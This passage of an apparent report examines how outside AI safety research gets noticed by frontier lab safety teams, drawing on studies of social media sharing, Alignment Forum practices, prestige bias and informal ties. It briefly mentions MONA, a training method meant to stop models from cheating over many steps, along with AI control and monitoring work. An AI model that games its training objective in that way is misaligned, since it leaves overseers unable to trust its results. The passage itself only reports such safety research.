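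Weissburg and colleagues found that the share of papers in the top half for citations was 19 percentage points higher among shared papers than among unshared ones. For the top tenth, the gap was 9 points. The formula adjusts for quality by subtracting the gap in review scores. If, in a hypothetical case, 52% of shared papers and 50% of unshared ones were in the top half for review scores, the 19-point gap would shrink to an effect of 17 points. The study's adjusted effects were smaller than the original gaps, though all were still distinguishable from zero.

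The adjustment relies on a strong assumption that whatever makes a shared paper more citable raises its review scores by as much as its citations. A paper with a striking demonstration or easily reusable code may collect many citations without impressing reviewers, and someone who reads new papers every day may be good at spotting such papers. Review scores are also noisy, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and most pairs had no scores. Matching on venue, topic and author records doesn't solve the problem, because two papers can match on all of these and one can still be far more useful.

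An experimenter could remove this problem by choosing at random which papers to tweet. Weissburg and colleagues cite two randomised trials, by Tonia and colleagues in 2016 and Branch and colleagues in 2023, that found no significant effect on citations. Neither trial was about machine learning, where researchers use X more heavily. The two accounts also have far more followers than the accounts in earlier studies. The effect of a post by AK is probably above zero but smaller than the medians suggest.

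### Whose papers get shared

From 2018 to 2021, the papers that both accounts shared were more likely than AI preprints worldwide to have authors with US affiliations. Weissburg and colleagues warn that their data may exaggerate this skew, because someone who works abroad for an American organisation counts as American and because they could not identify an affiliation for many papers. Men made up about 80% of the first authors whose gender they could infer, close to their 77% share of new computing PhDs in the US.

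The study did not test whether the accounts favour prestigious institutions, leaving that question for later research, so it cannot show whether an unaffiliated author has a fair chance of being shared. It also covers general machine learning accounts and measures citations from the whole field, of which lab safety teams are a small part. Safety researchers have had narrower feeds too. A commenter on the 2022 LessWrong post recommended a Twitter account and a Reddit forum that regularly shared arXiv papers about safety. An outsider with a paper on AI control might reach more of the right people through such a feed than through AK.

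Ranking labs by how often they cite outside work could also make Anthropic look less interested in that work than it is. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on its own websites and not on arXiv, and citation databases cover web articles less reliably than papers. If an Anthropic article cites an outside preprint, the citation may go unrecorded, while the same citation in a Google DeepMind arXiv paper would probably be counted. Correcting for this would require collecting the references from Anthropic's sites.

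## Alignment Forum posts and lab research blogs

Many safety researchers use the Alignment Forum to share work that is too short, too early or too speculative for an arXiv paper. The forum opened in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* reports that several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by August 2021. The forum's rule of thumb is that anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting.

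### How a post gets onto the forum

The same team runs the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which share a database. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, but LessWrong covers many subjects besides AI, and only some of its posts appear on the Alignment Forum.

An outsider can post on LessWrong and wait for an Alignment Forum member or administrator to promote the post to the forum. In August 2021, the forum's team also began letting outsiders submit work directly. Administrators decide within three days and give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a post. Meanwhile, the post is live on LessWrong, where administrators can watch how people react. They will probably accept it if several forum members are discussing it.

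A post rejected from the Alignment Forum stays on LessWrong, where lab researchers can still find it, but they have to look through much more material. The Alignment Forum exists to spare them that work. Replying to the complaint *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), one of its administrators recalled that when the team set up the forum, they asked researchers what they wanted. Almost all said they would not take part in an open forum because the quality would be too low. The team accepted that a strict filter would also keep out some good posts.

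Readers vote on posts, and the votes give each post a score called karma. LessWrong ranks recent posts higher if they have more karma and lower as they age, so a post that gets few votes in its first days soon drops out of sight. The Alignment Forum has a separate karma score based on its members' votes. A fairly small group therefore decides both what appears on the forum and how highly it scores.

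Karma can differ greatly between posts of similar quality. In December 2023, Google DeepMind researchers posted a five-part study of how language models recall facts, with all parts going up within about two minutes. The first part received 109 karma and the other four between 12 and 27, according to the profile page of Shah, who leads the lab's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Since all five came from the same project, the most likely explanation is that many readers didn't go past the first.

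### Membership and trust

In 2021 the Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's work. They came from DeepMind, OpenAI, academic groups and nonprofits, or collaborated with people who worked there. The forum's team was likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited about someone's work, and a job in alignment research was not enough by itself.

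The administrator who answered the complaint compared members to curators. Most people with posts on the forum are not members, so an outsider can reach its readers without joining. But someone with the power to promote posts still has to notice the work, so the forum filters research through a personal network. Being known also helps people become members. An administrator once said that people could get in if the administrator recognised their name from good alignment work, or if they attended an event whose guests the team wanted as members.

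The complaint came from a doctoral student in interpretability who had applied for Alignment Forum membership three times without a reply. The student's co-author, Owen Shen, was a member and knew a moderator, so Shen asked on the student's behalf. About six months after first applying, the student then learned that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them. Shen eventually posted their joint review of 70 interpretability papers. The student was listed as a co-author but could not reply to comments on the forum.

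The administrator apologised and said that the site's chat button usually got an answer within 24 hours. Asking through a friend had probably slowed things down, because the moderator Shen knew had little to do with the Alignment Forum. Shen's membership got the review onto the forum, but the chat button, which neither of them knew about, was a better way to ask about joining than the personal contact.

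The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get this post onto the forum, though this was one person's experience from before direct submission existed. Another author, whose LessWrong posts sometimes appeared on the forum, found the selection haphazard and asked the team to either offer more control or remove the posts.

### How lab staff use the forum

Lab staff's own posts are the best evidence that they use these sites. In November 2025, the 20 most recent posts on Shah's LessWrong profile went back to July 2023, and all of them were about Google DeepMind's work, teaching or hiring. Seven linked to arXiv papers and three to the team's Medium blog. Nine had no outside link, so people read them on LessWrong itself.

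Use of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum varies between labs. In *Announcing*, a December 2025 LessWrong post introducing OpenAI's new alignment blog, an OpenAI researcher wrote that most researchers at the company were not on LessWrong. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that their team mostly posted its informal work, such as its interpretability updates, straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. An outsider who posts there therefore probably has a better chance of reaching Google DeepMind's safety researchers than OpenAI's. Anthropic comes up in the thread only as a lab that already had its own blog.

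These accounts are better evidence of where lab staff publish than of what they read, since someone can post a paper and answer comments without reading anyone else's work. However, one person in the thread asked OpenAI to copy its blog posts to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum because they would be more likely to see the posts there. At least some researchers in this circle rely on the forums to find work, even when a large company has published it on its own site.

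### What a lab's own blog adds

*Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, compares the blog to a lab notebook. OpenAI wanted a place to share ideas that were too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper, and to get feedback on them. The Alignment Forum has a similar purpose, but OpenAI's blog carries posts by its own staff. Outsiders can read it to learn what OpenAI is working on, but they have to publish their responses elsewhere.

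The Google DeepMind researcher doubted that a separate site does much for readers. They argued that it mainly attaches the company's brand to a post, which improves the company's reputation. The brand can also bring research more readers, but it does this for weak work as well as strong work. The researcher considered this a drawback for informal research, which has had less checking. The person who had suggested such a site for Google DeepMind agreed and withdrew the idea.

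If a company's name brings readers to a rough note regardless of its quality, an equally good note by an unknown outside author will get less attention. On the Alignment Forum, both notes at least appear in the same list under the same voting system, although a well-known author still has an advantage.

Posting on a separate site can help when its readers need a different explanation. Google DeepMind wrote two posts about a paper on MONA, a training method meant to stop models from cheating over many steps. The LessWrong post was for people heavily involved in AGI safety, and the Medium post was for machine learning researchers with some interest in the subject.

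By July 2026 the team had also started a Substack newsletter. Shah and Farquhar published their summary of the team's recent work there and copied it to the Alignment Forum. Cross-posting like this can keep lab blogs from drawing discussion away from the forum. If labs stop doing it, outsiders will lose one of the few places where they can question lab researchers in public and expect some of them to answer.

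### Early ideas, negative results and quick criticism

During the Alignment Forum's trial period in 2018, its team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see different kinds of content, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical alignment research scored 4.4, machine learning research like that of the OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams scored 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and assumptions scored 4.1. Few conferences would publish such discussion, and arXiv now considers computer science position papers only after peer review. The survey is small and eight years old, and not all respondents were lab staff, but it suggests that the forum's first readers valued informal argument almost as much as new results.

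Negative results can also score well. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its mostly disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The post received 117 points, compared with 63 for the team's post a year earlier about an improved type of sparse autoencoder. An outsider planning to work on the technique could learn from the post that a major lab was moving away from it.

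The forum's greatest advantage over a conference is speed. OpenAI's first blog post described research on how to safely build AI that can recursively improve itself. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement, Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, objected that a safety team should also find out whether this can be done safely at all, and argue against it if not. An OpenAI researcher agreed that nobody should do it if it couldn't be done safely, and said the post should have mentioned this. OpenAI then added a link to an earlier statement, now included in a footnote, that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

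Habryka's objection changed the wording of a blog post, but there is no sign that it changed any research. OpenAI's staff also had more reason to answer Habryka, who runs the site, than to answer a stranger. Public cases in which an unknown author's forum post changed a lab's work are much harder to find, partly because a lab researcher can use a post's idea without leaving a comment.

### Thin review, poor indexing and academic distrust

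Users can vote on a forum post without reading it, and no editor assigns posts to experts, although the forum's founders described voting as a form of peer review. By August 2021, posts had averaged four or five comments each. Even Shah's posts sometimes get little discussion. One about a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its components had no comments, while a job advertisement received 19.

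Riedel and colleagues point out that forums generally don't certify the quality of work or give it institutional standing. A lab researcher usually has to judge a forum post without an independent review. High karma shows that readers liked the post, though they may have liked its conclusion more than its evidence.

Forum posts are also easy to miss in a literature search, which is the main argument for putting some of them on arXiv as well. One group counted AI companies' published safety papers by searching arXiv and the companies' websites. The count included informal updates from Anthropic, because Anthropic's website linked to them as papers, but left out forum posts that a Google DeepMind researcher considered comparable. A search that can miss a lab's own posts is even more likely to miss an independent author's.

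Academics may distrust the forum because of its connection with LessWrong, which grew out of a community focused on improving human reasoning. The doctoral student did not want the interpretability review to appear only on the forum, because academic readers would see LessWrong as a site about rationality. They might also be put off by having to post on LessWrong and hope for promotion before joining a discussion about AI safety. According to the student, candidates for professorships at the time avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks for fear of losing an offer.

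The administrator replied that closed discussion is normal in academia and that the forum had made much more of the field's debate public. The student answered that anyone can, in principle, get a paper into a conference and then attend it. Both were describing real openness, since the forum lets everyone read the discussion and conferences publish a procedure for joining theirs. The major conferences now accept far more safety papers than they did in 2021, so academic attitudes to AI safety have probably improved, but academics may still not trust the forum.

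### Rules on AI-written posts

Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so authors must follow LessWrong's rules on AI-written text. Under a policy adopted in 2026, they must put such text in a labelled block, including text that a person wrote and a language model substantially revised, or that a model wrote and a person edited. They may use a model for light editing or research. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a set threshold on its AI-text detector, even those by established users. In a separate notice, LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text.

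The site's moderators want readers to be able to assume that an author believes what a post says and can explain why. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected that the site's policy on AI writing treated very different kinds of AI help alike. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere if he had been required to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the AI detector had not flagged them. Habryka also offered to let authors ask for an exemption before publishing if they had used AI heavily but stood behind every statement.

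The policy probably saves lab researchers from reading a lot of poor work, since moderators say new users submit a large number of AI-written posts every day. It is hardest on newcomers who have good ideas but write English badly. They can use a model to find mistakes in their first post, but not to rewrite it.

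## How the institution on the author line affects attention

A research paper usually names its authors' institutions near the title, so readers see them before the abstract. Suppose a lab researcher opens a paper from Stanford and skips one from a university they have never heard of. The name may have influenced that choice, but Stanford also attracts strong researchers and can pay for more computing power, so its papers may deserve more attention on average.

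Adjusting for citations only partly solves this problem, because citations also depend on how much attention a paper gets. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers have to change the name while keeping the work the same.

Researchers can rarely run experiments on prestige bias in peer review. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, a study of computer systems conferences, explains that authors usually can't submit a paper to two places at once, and that organisers can't freely experiment with decisions that affect people's careers.

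*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 prestigious papers to the journals that had already published them, using false names and invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine rejected the paper. This result may overstate the effect of the names and institutions, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison. Reviewers disagree so often that the journals might have rejected some of those too.

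### The same discovery from a university and a company

Sometimes two teams make the same discovery independently and publish it at about the same time. *Made in academia* (Bikard, 2018) used these "paper twins" to test whether inventors pay less attention to a discovery when it comes from a university.

Scientists who think two teams deserve equal credit for a discovery tend to cite their papers side by side, so Bikard searched for pairs that other papers consistently cited together. Bikard started from the references in 42,106 articles in leading journals and found 720 such pairs. Only 49 had one paper from academia and one from industry. Some papers belonged to more than one pair, so the 49 pairs covered 39 discoveries and 90 papers.

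In one case, Rockefeller University and Millennium Pharmaceuticals both reported a mutation that explains obesity in diabetic mice. A San Diego company, X-Ceptor, later patented a method for treating obesity and other diseases. Its patent cited the Millennium paper but not the Rockefeller one.

Bikard looked for the same choice in 479 patents, leaving out those from organisations where any of the papers' authors worked. In 43% of cases the inventors cited all the twins. In the other 57%, they were twice as likely to cite the company's paper. For a pair of papers, that works out roughly as follows:

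- Company paper: 43% + (2/3 × 57%) = 81%
- University paper: 43% + (1/3 × 57%) = 62%

The university paper's chance of a citation was therefore about 23% lower.

The twin papers were not identical, so Bikard had ten postdoctoral researchers compare anonymised copies. They found the university papers more detailed, but saw no significant difference in clarity, sophistication or practical emphasis. Personal acquaintance did not explain the gap either, since it remained after Bikard removed every case in which an inventor had once written a paper with one of the authors.

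Inventors favoured the company's paper even when its twin came from one of ten top institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The gap seemed to shrink as a discovery aged, perhaps because later research had shown whether it held up. Both results come from dividing an already small sample, so they are less certain than the main result.

Bikard's interviews suggest why inventors preferred company papers. A senior scientist at a biotechnology firm said that academics aim to publish in a high-profile journal, while a company has to get a drug approved and will fail if its results are wrong. Another interviewee would give much weight to promising data from a competitor but would be more sceptical of the same paper from an academic lab. Trusting company papers more could be sensible. Bikard cites estimates that only 11% to 49% of academic studies can be reproduced, but did not test whether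 company papers do better.

The twin design makes this unusually strong evidence that the source of a discovery matters in itself. But the evidence comes from 39 prominent discoveries, mostly in the life sciences.

### Work from an industry's regional centres

An institution's location can also affect whether companies use its research. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Bikard and Marx, 2019) defines a hub as the area within 50 miles of a city where, over five years, companies produce at least five patents in a narrow technical field and more than 5% of all patents in that field. Dallas is a hub for semiconductors, for example, but Boston is not.

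Bikard and Marx examined about 10.2 million academic papers. Only 3.8% came from hubs, but company patents cited these papers 4.6 times as often as the rest. Hub papers were also more applied and more cited by other scientists. After adjusting for these differences and for the prestige of the authors and their institutions, Bikard and Marx still found that hub papers received 112% more patent citations.

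A comparison of 316 academic papers describing 147 simultaneous discoveries found that companies were only 10.1% more likely to cite a paper from a hub than one from elsewhere reporting the same discovery.

The fall from 112% to 10.1% shows how much a conventional adjustment can miss, even with data on millions of papers. However, Bikard and Marx think the smaller figure understates the effect for ordinary papers, because the papers in twin sets are already well known and a good location probably does more for a paper that few people would otherwise notice.

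Hubs drew attention from distant companies as well as local ones. The effect was clearest in hubs that hosted many conferences, where academics and company scientists could meet, and shared co-authors did not explain it. For AI safety, the closest equivalents are probably the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where the three best-known frontier labs have their headquarters. An outside researcher who works in either place may gain some attention from the location itself, although being there also makes it easier to get to know lab staff.

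### Reviewers who could see the names

Tomkins and colleagues ran their experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and let only one group see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group.

They used the scores from reviewers who could not see the names to measure each paper's quality. They then estimated how the authors' identities changed the odds that the other reviewers would give it a positive score:

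Odds of a positive score = e^(constant + *b* × quality + *c* × author characteristics)

The coefficient for having an author from a top company was 0.74, which multiplies the odds by e^0.74 = 2.10. The table gives the main results, with the 95% intervals also converted to odds ratios.

| At least one author is | Papers | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31–3.35 |
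| Famous in the field | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05–2.53 |
| From a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 |

"Famous" meant at least 100 publications and at least three earlier WSDM papers. The intervals overlap heavily, so the results do not show that a company's name helps more than a university's.

Multiplying the odds of a positive score raises its probability by a smaller factor. If a paper has a 25% chance of a positive score, or odds of 1 to 3, multiplying the odds by 2.10 raises the chance to 41%, and multiplying them by 1.58 raises it to 34%. These are still large changes for information that is not part of the research.

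The true effects may be smaller. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. One problem is that scores from two reviewers who could not see the names had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of a paper's quality. If top companies submit better papers, some of the difference in quality could be mistaken for an effect of the name.

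However, the papers themselves were anonymous for everyone, and reviewers saw the names only on the conference website. This may have made the names less influential than usual.

Before reviewing anything, committee members marked the papers they wanted to review. This is closer to what a lab researcher does when choosing what to read, and names mattered much less at this stage. Reviewers who could see names and affiliations had 1.17 times the odds of choosing a paper from a top company and 1.13 times the odds of choosing one from a top university. Having a famous author made no statistically clear difference. The list of papers showed only authors' names, and reviewers had to click through to see the institutions, so affiliation might have had a larger effect if it had been displayed more prominently.

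Experiments in other fields give mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers a fabricated paper credited to two past presidents of the field's American academy. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable. But in an experiment with 1,498 economics papers, showing the names helped authors at mid-ranked institutions and made no significant difference for those at the highest- or lowest-ranked ones.

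INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) describes a more recent experiment in which Timothy Pleskac and colleagues had each of 530 conference submissions assessed by at least three reviewers who saw the authors' names and at least three who did not. Differences between individual reviewers had by far the strongest effect on the assessments. Showing names favoured senior co-authors, but also first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists.

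Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is good, but a busy reader first decides whether it is relevant. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people rated the same abstracts with a source in either a high-income or a low-income country. On a 100-point scale, the high-income source raised the average rating for relevance by 4.5 points. It raised the rating for strength of evidence by only 1.35 points, which could have been due to chance. Both effects are small, but they suggest that readers can find work less relevant because of its source, even when they consider its evidence about equally strong.

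### Names hidden behind "et al."

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, accidentally created a test of how author names affect readers who choose what to read. Anyone can propose a standard by submitting a draft, which the IETF announces by email. In the early 2000s, members received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, for a total of more than 1,800 pages.

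In *Status, Quality, and Attention*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) measured how much an author's name affected a proposal's chance of publication. They relied on the fact that staff sometimes shortened the author list in an announcement to "et al." when they were busy, particularly before meetings. Readers could still find every name on the first page of the draft.

They give more detail in a 2009 draft, *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, which treats authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group. Busy periods might have hurt every proposal, so Simcoe and Waguespack subtracted the change for ordinary authors:

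Effect of the name = (change in publication rate when "et al." hides a chair) − (change when it hides only other authors)

In Simcoe and Waguespack's simplest analysis, proposals with a visible chair among the authors were 10 percentage points more likely to be published than proposals without one. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 of those points, about two-thirds of the advantage. In the published version, they estimated that names could explain up to three-quarters of it.

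They found no such effect for proposals that working groups had already taken up, and often commissioned. Members already had a reason to read these proposals, whoever wrote them. About 47% of them were published, compared with 7% of the others.

Names also affected how much discussion a proposal received. When an announcement hid a chair's name, members discussed the draft on fewer mailing lists. Discussion can help authors find mistakes and improve their work, so a proposal may become better because a name attracted readers. Anyone who later compared only the finished documents could conclude that the famous author had deserved the attention from the start.

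Readers can infer several things from an author's name. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for authors' earlier IETF publications, hiding the names of people with more publications still reduced a proposal's chances of publication, but hiding a chair's name had no separate effect. Readers may have been responding more to an author's record than to a title. Their response may have been reasonable, because published proposals by chairs received about as many patent citations as those by other authors. If members had made it easier for chairs to publish, chairs' proposals should have received fewer citations.

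The key comparison relies on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair, and it concerns people rather than institutions. But these readers were in much the same position as lab researchers, with more documents than they could read and no obligation to read any particular one. Many apparently did not open a draft to see who wrote it, though this took little effort.

### Citations and co-authorship between industry and academia

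Data on AI papers show how much industry and academia cite each other and work together, but not whether an institution's name caused the pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, including ICLR and ICML, with each paper's funders identified mainly from its acknowledgements.

Industry-funded papers' share of citations was about 2 percentage points higher in other industry-funded papers than on average across all funding types. Gnewuch and colleagues call this moderate insularity. Papers with public or nonprofit funding cited their own group even further above the average, as did papers with no recorded funding.

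Industry-funded work also included widely used software and models, which everyone had good reasons to cite. From 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. But funding explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

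These figures are a weak guide to frontier labs today. The data end in 2022, and a university paper with a company grant counts as industry-funded. Gnewuch and colleagues also think companies have been moving away from conferences towards preprints and their own websites, which would leave much of their recent work out of the data.

Co-authorship data are more recent. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 127,065 AI preprints that authors posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper as academic, industry or mixed, and then calculated an index:

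Collaboration index = observed share of mixed papers ÷ share expected if authors teamed up at random

Maganur and Kejriwal found that academics and industry researchers worked together less often than chance predicts in every major subfield they examined. The index values were all well below 1, the value expected by chance.

A rough calculation shows why the index is so low. Their paper counts suggest that a little over a fifth of authors work in industry. If five authors came together at random, there would be about a 72% chance that the team included both groups:

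1 − 0.78⁵ − 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.71, or 0.72 with less rounding

In 2025, Maganur and Kejriwal could classify about 17% of papers as mixed. Checking a sample of the papers they could not classify suggests the true share was closer to 28%. Dividing these shares by 72% gives an index of about 0.23 to 0.38.

Random mixing is a very demanding standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues, so researchers at two universities would also fall far short of it. Industry can look quite open in the same data. Among the classified papers from 2025, 7,441 had both industry and academic authors and 2,594 had only industry authors, so about three-quarters of the papers with an industry author also had an academic one.

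Industry here means any company, from a start-up to Google. The data cover AI research in general, so they cannot show how often frontier labs' safety teams work with outsiders, or show divisions within the field such as the one between AI safety and AI ethics authors.

### What carries over to lab safety teams

The evidence on inventors applies only loosely to whether a lab researcher notices a paper. Inventors who cite a paper in a patent know about it, but they may also know about papers they don't cite. US rules let them cite just one of two papers that disclose the same thing, and the inventors Bikard interviewed usually named the one that came to mind first. Patent citations therefore reflect what inventors noticed, remembered and trusted, but we can't tell from them which of these the institution affected. Still, they make it plausible that lab staff would remember a result from another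 lab more readily than the same result from a university.

The IETF emails are better evidence about whether someone opens a paper. If lab researchers behave similarly, a familiar name should help most when a paper arrives with nothing else to recommend it, and much less once a colleague has flagged it as relevant to a current project. However, safety researchers may respond more to an author's previous work than to the author's employer, as IETF members seem to have done.

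The conference experiment mainly concerns how much readers believe a paper. It suggests that a lab researcher could judge the same study more generously if it came from Google than from an unknown university. This advantage may persist even when labs can test claims themselves. Drug companies also try to reproduce academic results before building on them, yet inventors still preferred company papers. Affiliation could influence which claims a lab tests, even if it had no effect on how the lab judged the results.

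A lab researcher may also infer something real about an experiment from its authors' affiliation. Lab authors can examine the internals of their company's best model and retrain it, while a university team may have to use a smaller model or one that it can only query. A lab researcher may therefore prefer another lab's paper because its evidence comes from a more capable system. Bikard's twin papers report the same discovery, which largely rules out this kind of difference, so we cannot tell from the 23% gap how large a preference for lab papers would be in AI safety, or how much of it would be unfair.

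Why lab staff give a paper less attention affects what an outside researcher can do about it. If the staff doubt that a result holds for stronger models, the researcher can look for a way to test one. Access to stronger models would help less if the staff were reacting to the university's name.

Many organisations that do outside safety work, such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, would not count as a top university or company in the WSDM experiment. Lab safety staff may still know them better than many famous universities, so general prestige could be a poor guide to whose work the staff open.

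A lab could test this by sending its safety staff a regular list of new outside papers and hiding the authors and institutions from a random half of the recipients. Comparing which papers the two groups opened would show how much the names mattered, without relying on patents, reviews or citations.

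## Former staff and informal ties

A lab researcher may ignore a stranger's paper in a list of new preprints but open it when a former colleague sends it. An informal tie is a personal connection between an outside researcher and lab staff, such as past employment, mentorship, friendship, or a shared office or chat group. Through these ties, people can alert lab staff to a paper, vouch for its author, or tell the author in advance what a lab needs. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

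### Papers that arrive by word of mouth

The clearest public account of how someone from a frontier lab finds papers comes from Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and later worked at the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit (Filan, 2021). In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum, Christiano (2021) said he kept up with research mostly by word of mouth. He knew the authors, or someone sent him a link or posted it in a Slack channel he belonged to. He sometimes browsed arXiv or conference proceedings but rarely found much of value there.

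Christiano also searched for papers himself. Sometimes he wanted to know whether anyone had made progress on a particular problem, and only this kind of search gives an unknown author much of a chance. More often he was curious about what certain people had been doing, and checked whether he had missed one of their papers.

Christiano had already left OpenAI when he wrote this, and said he had kept up less well since. That may be because colleagues were no longer sending him papers. But he also said he had left largely to do more theoretical work, which may have required less reading of new papers. This is one person's account from 2021, when far fewer safety papers were coming out.

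Newer accounts by lab staff are hard to find. *A lot is happening. How do you keep on top of things?* describes how one person follows AI news, though they don't say that they work at a lab. They list private Slack and Signal groups among their most useful daily sources. They read only about a fifth of the items they save for later, so even a paper they save will probably go unread. In *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff recalls that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". That remark is about ideas leaving a lab, but the same conversations could bring outside ideas in.

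Better evidence that ties help people notice papers comes from mathematics. Head, Li and Minondo (2019), in *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows*, combined citation records with a database of who supervised whose doctorate. They could therefore see whether the authors of two papers had ever written together, worked in the same place, studied together or shared an adviser. Their model starts from the idea that authors cite a paper only if they know about it and it is relevant to their work:

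Tendency to cite a paper = awareness of the paper × its relevance

Mathematicians who know each other often work on similar problems, so they would cite each other fairly often even if they learned nothing through the tie. To account for this, Head and colleagues compared authors who had published in the same narrow field in the same year, and checked which of them cited a given paper. With their strictest controls, a single tie raised the odds of a citation by 46% on average. Without controls for subject, the estimates were much larger. Any one author is very unlikely to cite any one paper, so the absolute change is small. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 without a tie, it would be about 1.5 in 1,000 with one.

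Ties mattered more for papers that were recent, little cited or from another field, which are the papers a reader is least likely to find alone. This suggests that ties spread information, since a favour to a friend should be worth as much for an old, famous paper as for a new one. The direction of the effect also suggests this. Authors had seven times the normal odds of citing their doctoral adviser and three times the normal odds of citing their adviser's adviser. The effect was weaker, though still very large, when advisers cited their former students, and it disappeared for students of those students. If labs work similarly, a professor whose former students work at a lab is in a better position to be read there than a young researcher whose former professor works there.

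Mathematicians could find more and more papers online during the study period, which runs into the late 2000s. After 2004, distance between authors no longer had a statistically significant effect on citations once Head and colleagues controlled for ties, but the ties mattered as much as before. Free access to papers on arXiv may therefore not make personal recommendations much less useful.

### Vouching for an author

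Someone who recommends a paper can also tell a colleague that its author is careful, or that a surprising result survived several attempts to disprove it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found this kind of knowledge valuable when choosing people for his new team, Dovetail. He told Transformer that he could message someone he already knew, but had to vet strangers who applied first.

Altair was talking about hiring, and Dovetail is not a frontier lab. Checking a paper takes much less effort than checking a job applicant, because a reader can look at the method and stop after two pages. A lab researcher therefore has less need for a personal reference before opening a paper than Altair had before hiring a colleague.

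The comparison with hiring is closer when a lab considers using a result. Testing a new monitoring method on a large model may take weeks of engineering, and the team may discover a flaw only at the end. A trusted colleague's opinion of the author could help the team decide whether to start. This is plausible, but no one seems to have measured it at a lab. The mathematics study measured citations, so it can't show whether readers trusted a paper more because they knew its author.

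### Learning what a lab needs

Outside researchers often choose projects without knowing what labs have already tried. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes how they may repeat work that a lab has finished but not published, or avoid an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it. A short conversation with someone at a lab could prevent either mistake, if that person is free to answer.

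How often this happens depends on how much safety work labs keep to themselves, and people who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of that. The same post quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen saw more work on practical risks, such as hate speech and self-harm, than on risks from power-seeking AI. Two Anthropic researchers said that people there were generally free to publish, though the effort of writing things up was one limit.

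In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, tried to quantify what outsiders miss. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5, which was close to the median view of the lab staff he had asked.

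The guess applies to someone who already has many ties. Shlegeris talks to researchers at frontier labs constantly, and they tell him a good deal that is neither widely known nor commercially important. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of. He also hears gossip about one lab from friends at another, so a tie to one company can provide information about several. A researcher with no such contacts would probably need a larger *n*, though nobody has estimated how much larger.

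An average of 2.5 months also combines very different delays. OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, and finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By 2026 labs were releasing models faster, and Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally. But outsiders may never learn some of what Shlegeris considers most important, such as how labs train a model's character or handle alignment problems that come up in training. He thinks a technical employee has closed more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive.

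For someone choosing a research project, the permanent gaps are probably worse than the delays. A team that hears about a new model two months late can still test its method on it, but a team that doesn't know how labs carry out safety training may spend a year improving a procedure that no lab uses.

Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink in the short term, as competition pushes labs to release models sooner. It could then grow if AI greatly speeds up AI research and one company gets far enough ahead to keep its best models private. Gossip might also stop reaching outsiders. They would then know least at a time when being two months behind could make much of their work irrelevant.

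Lab staff who advise outside projects, as Google DeepMind's safety team does, can also steer them away from questions the lab has already answered. However, Shlegeris was estimating the value of information and did not look at whether labs read work by well-informed outsiders more.

### People who have worked on both sides

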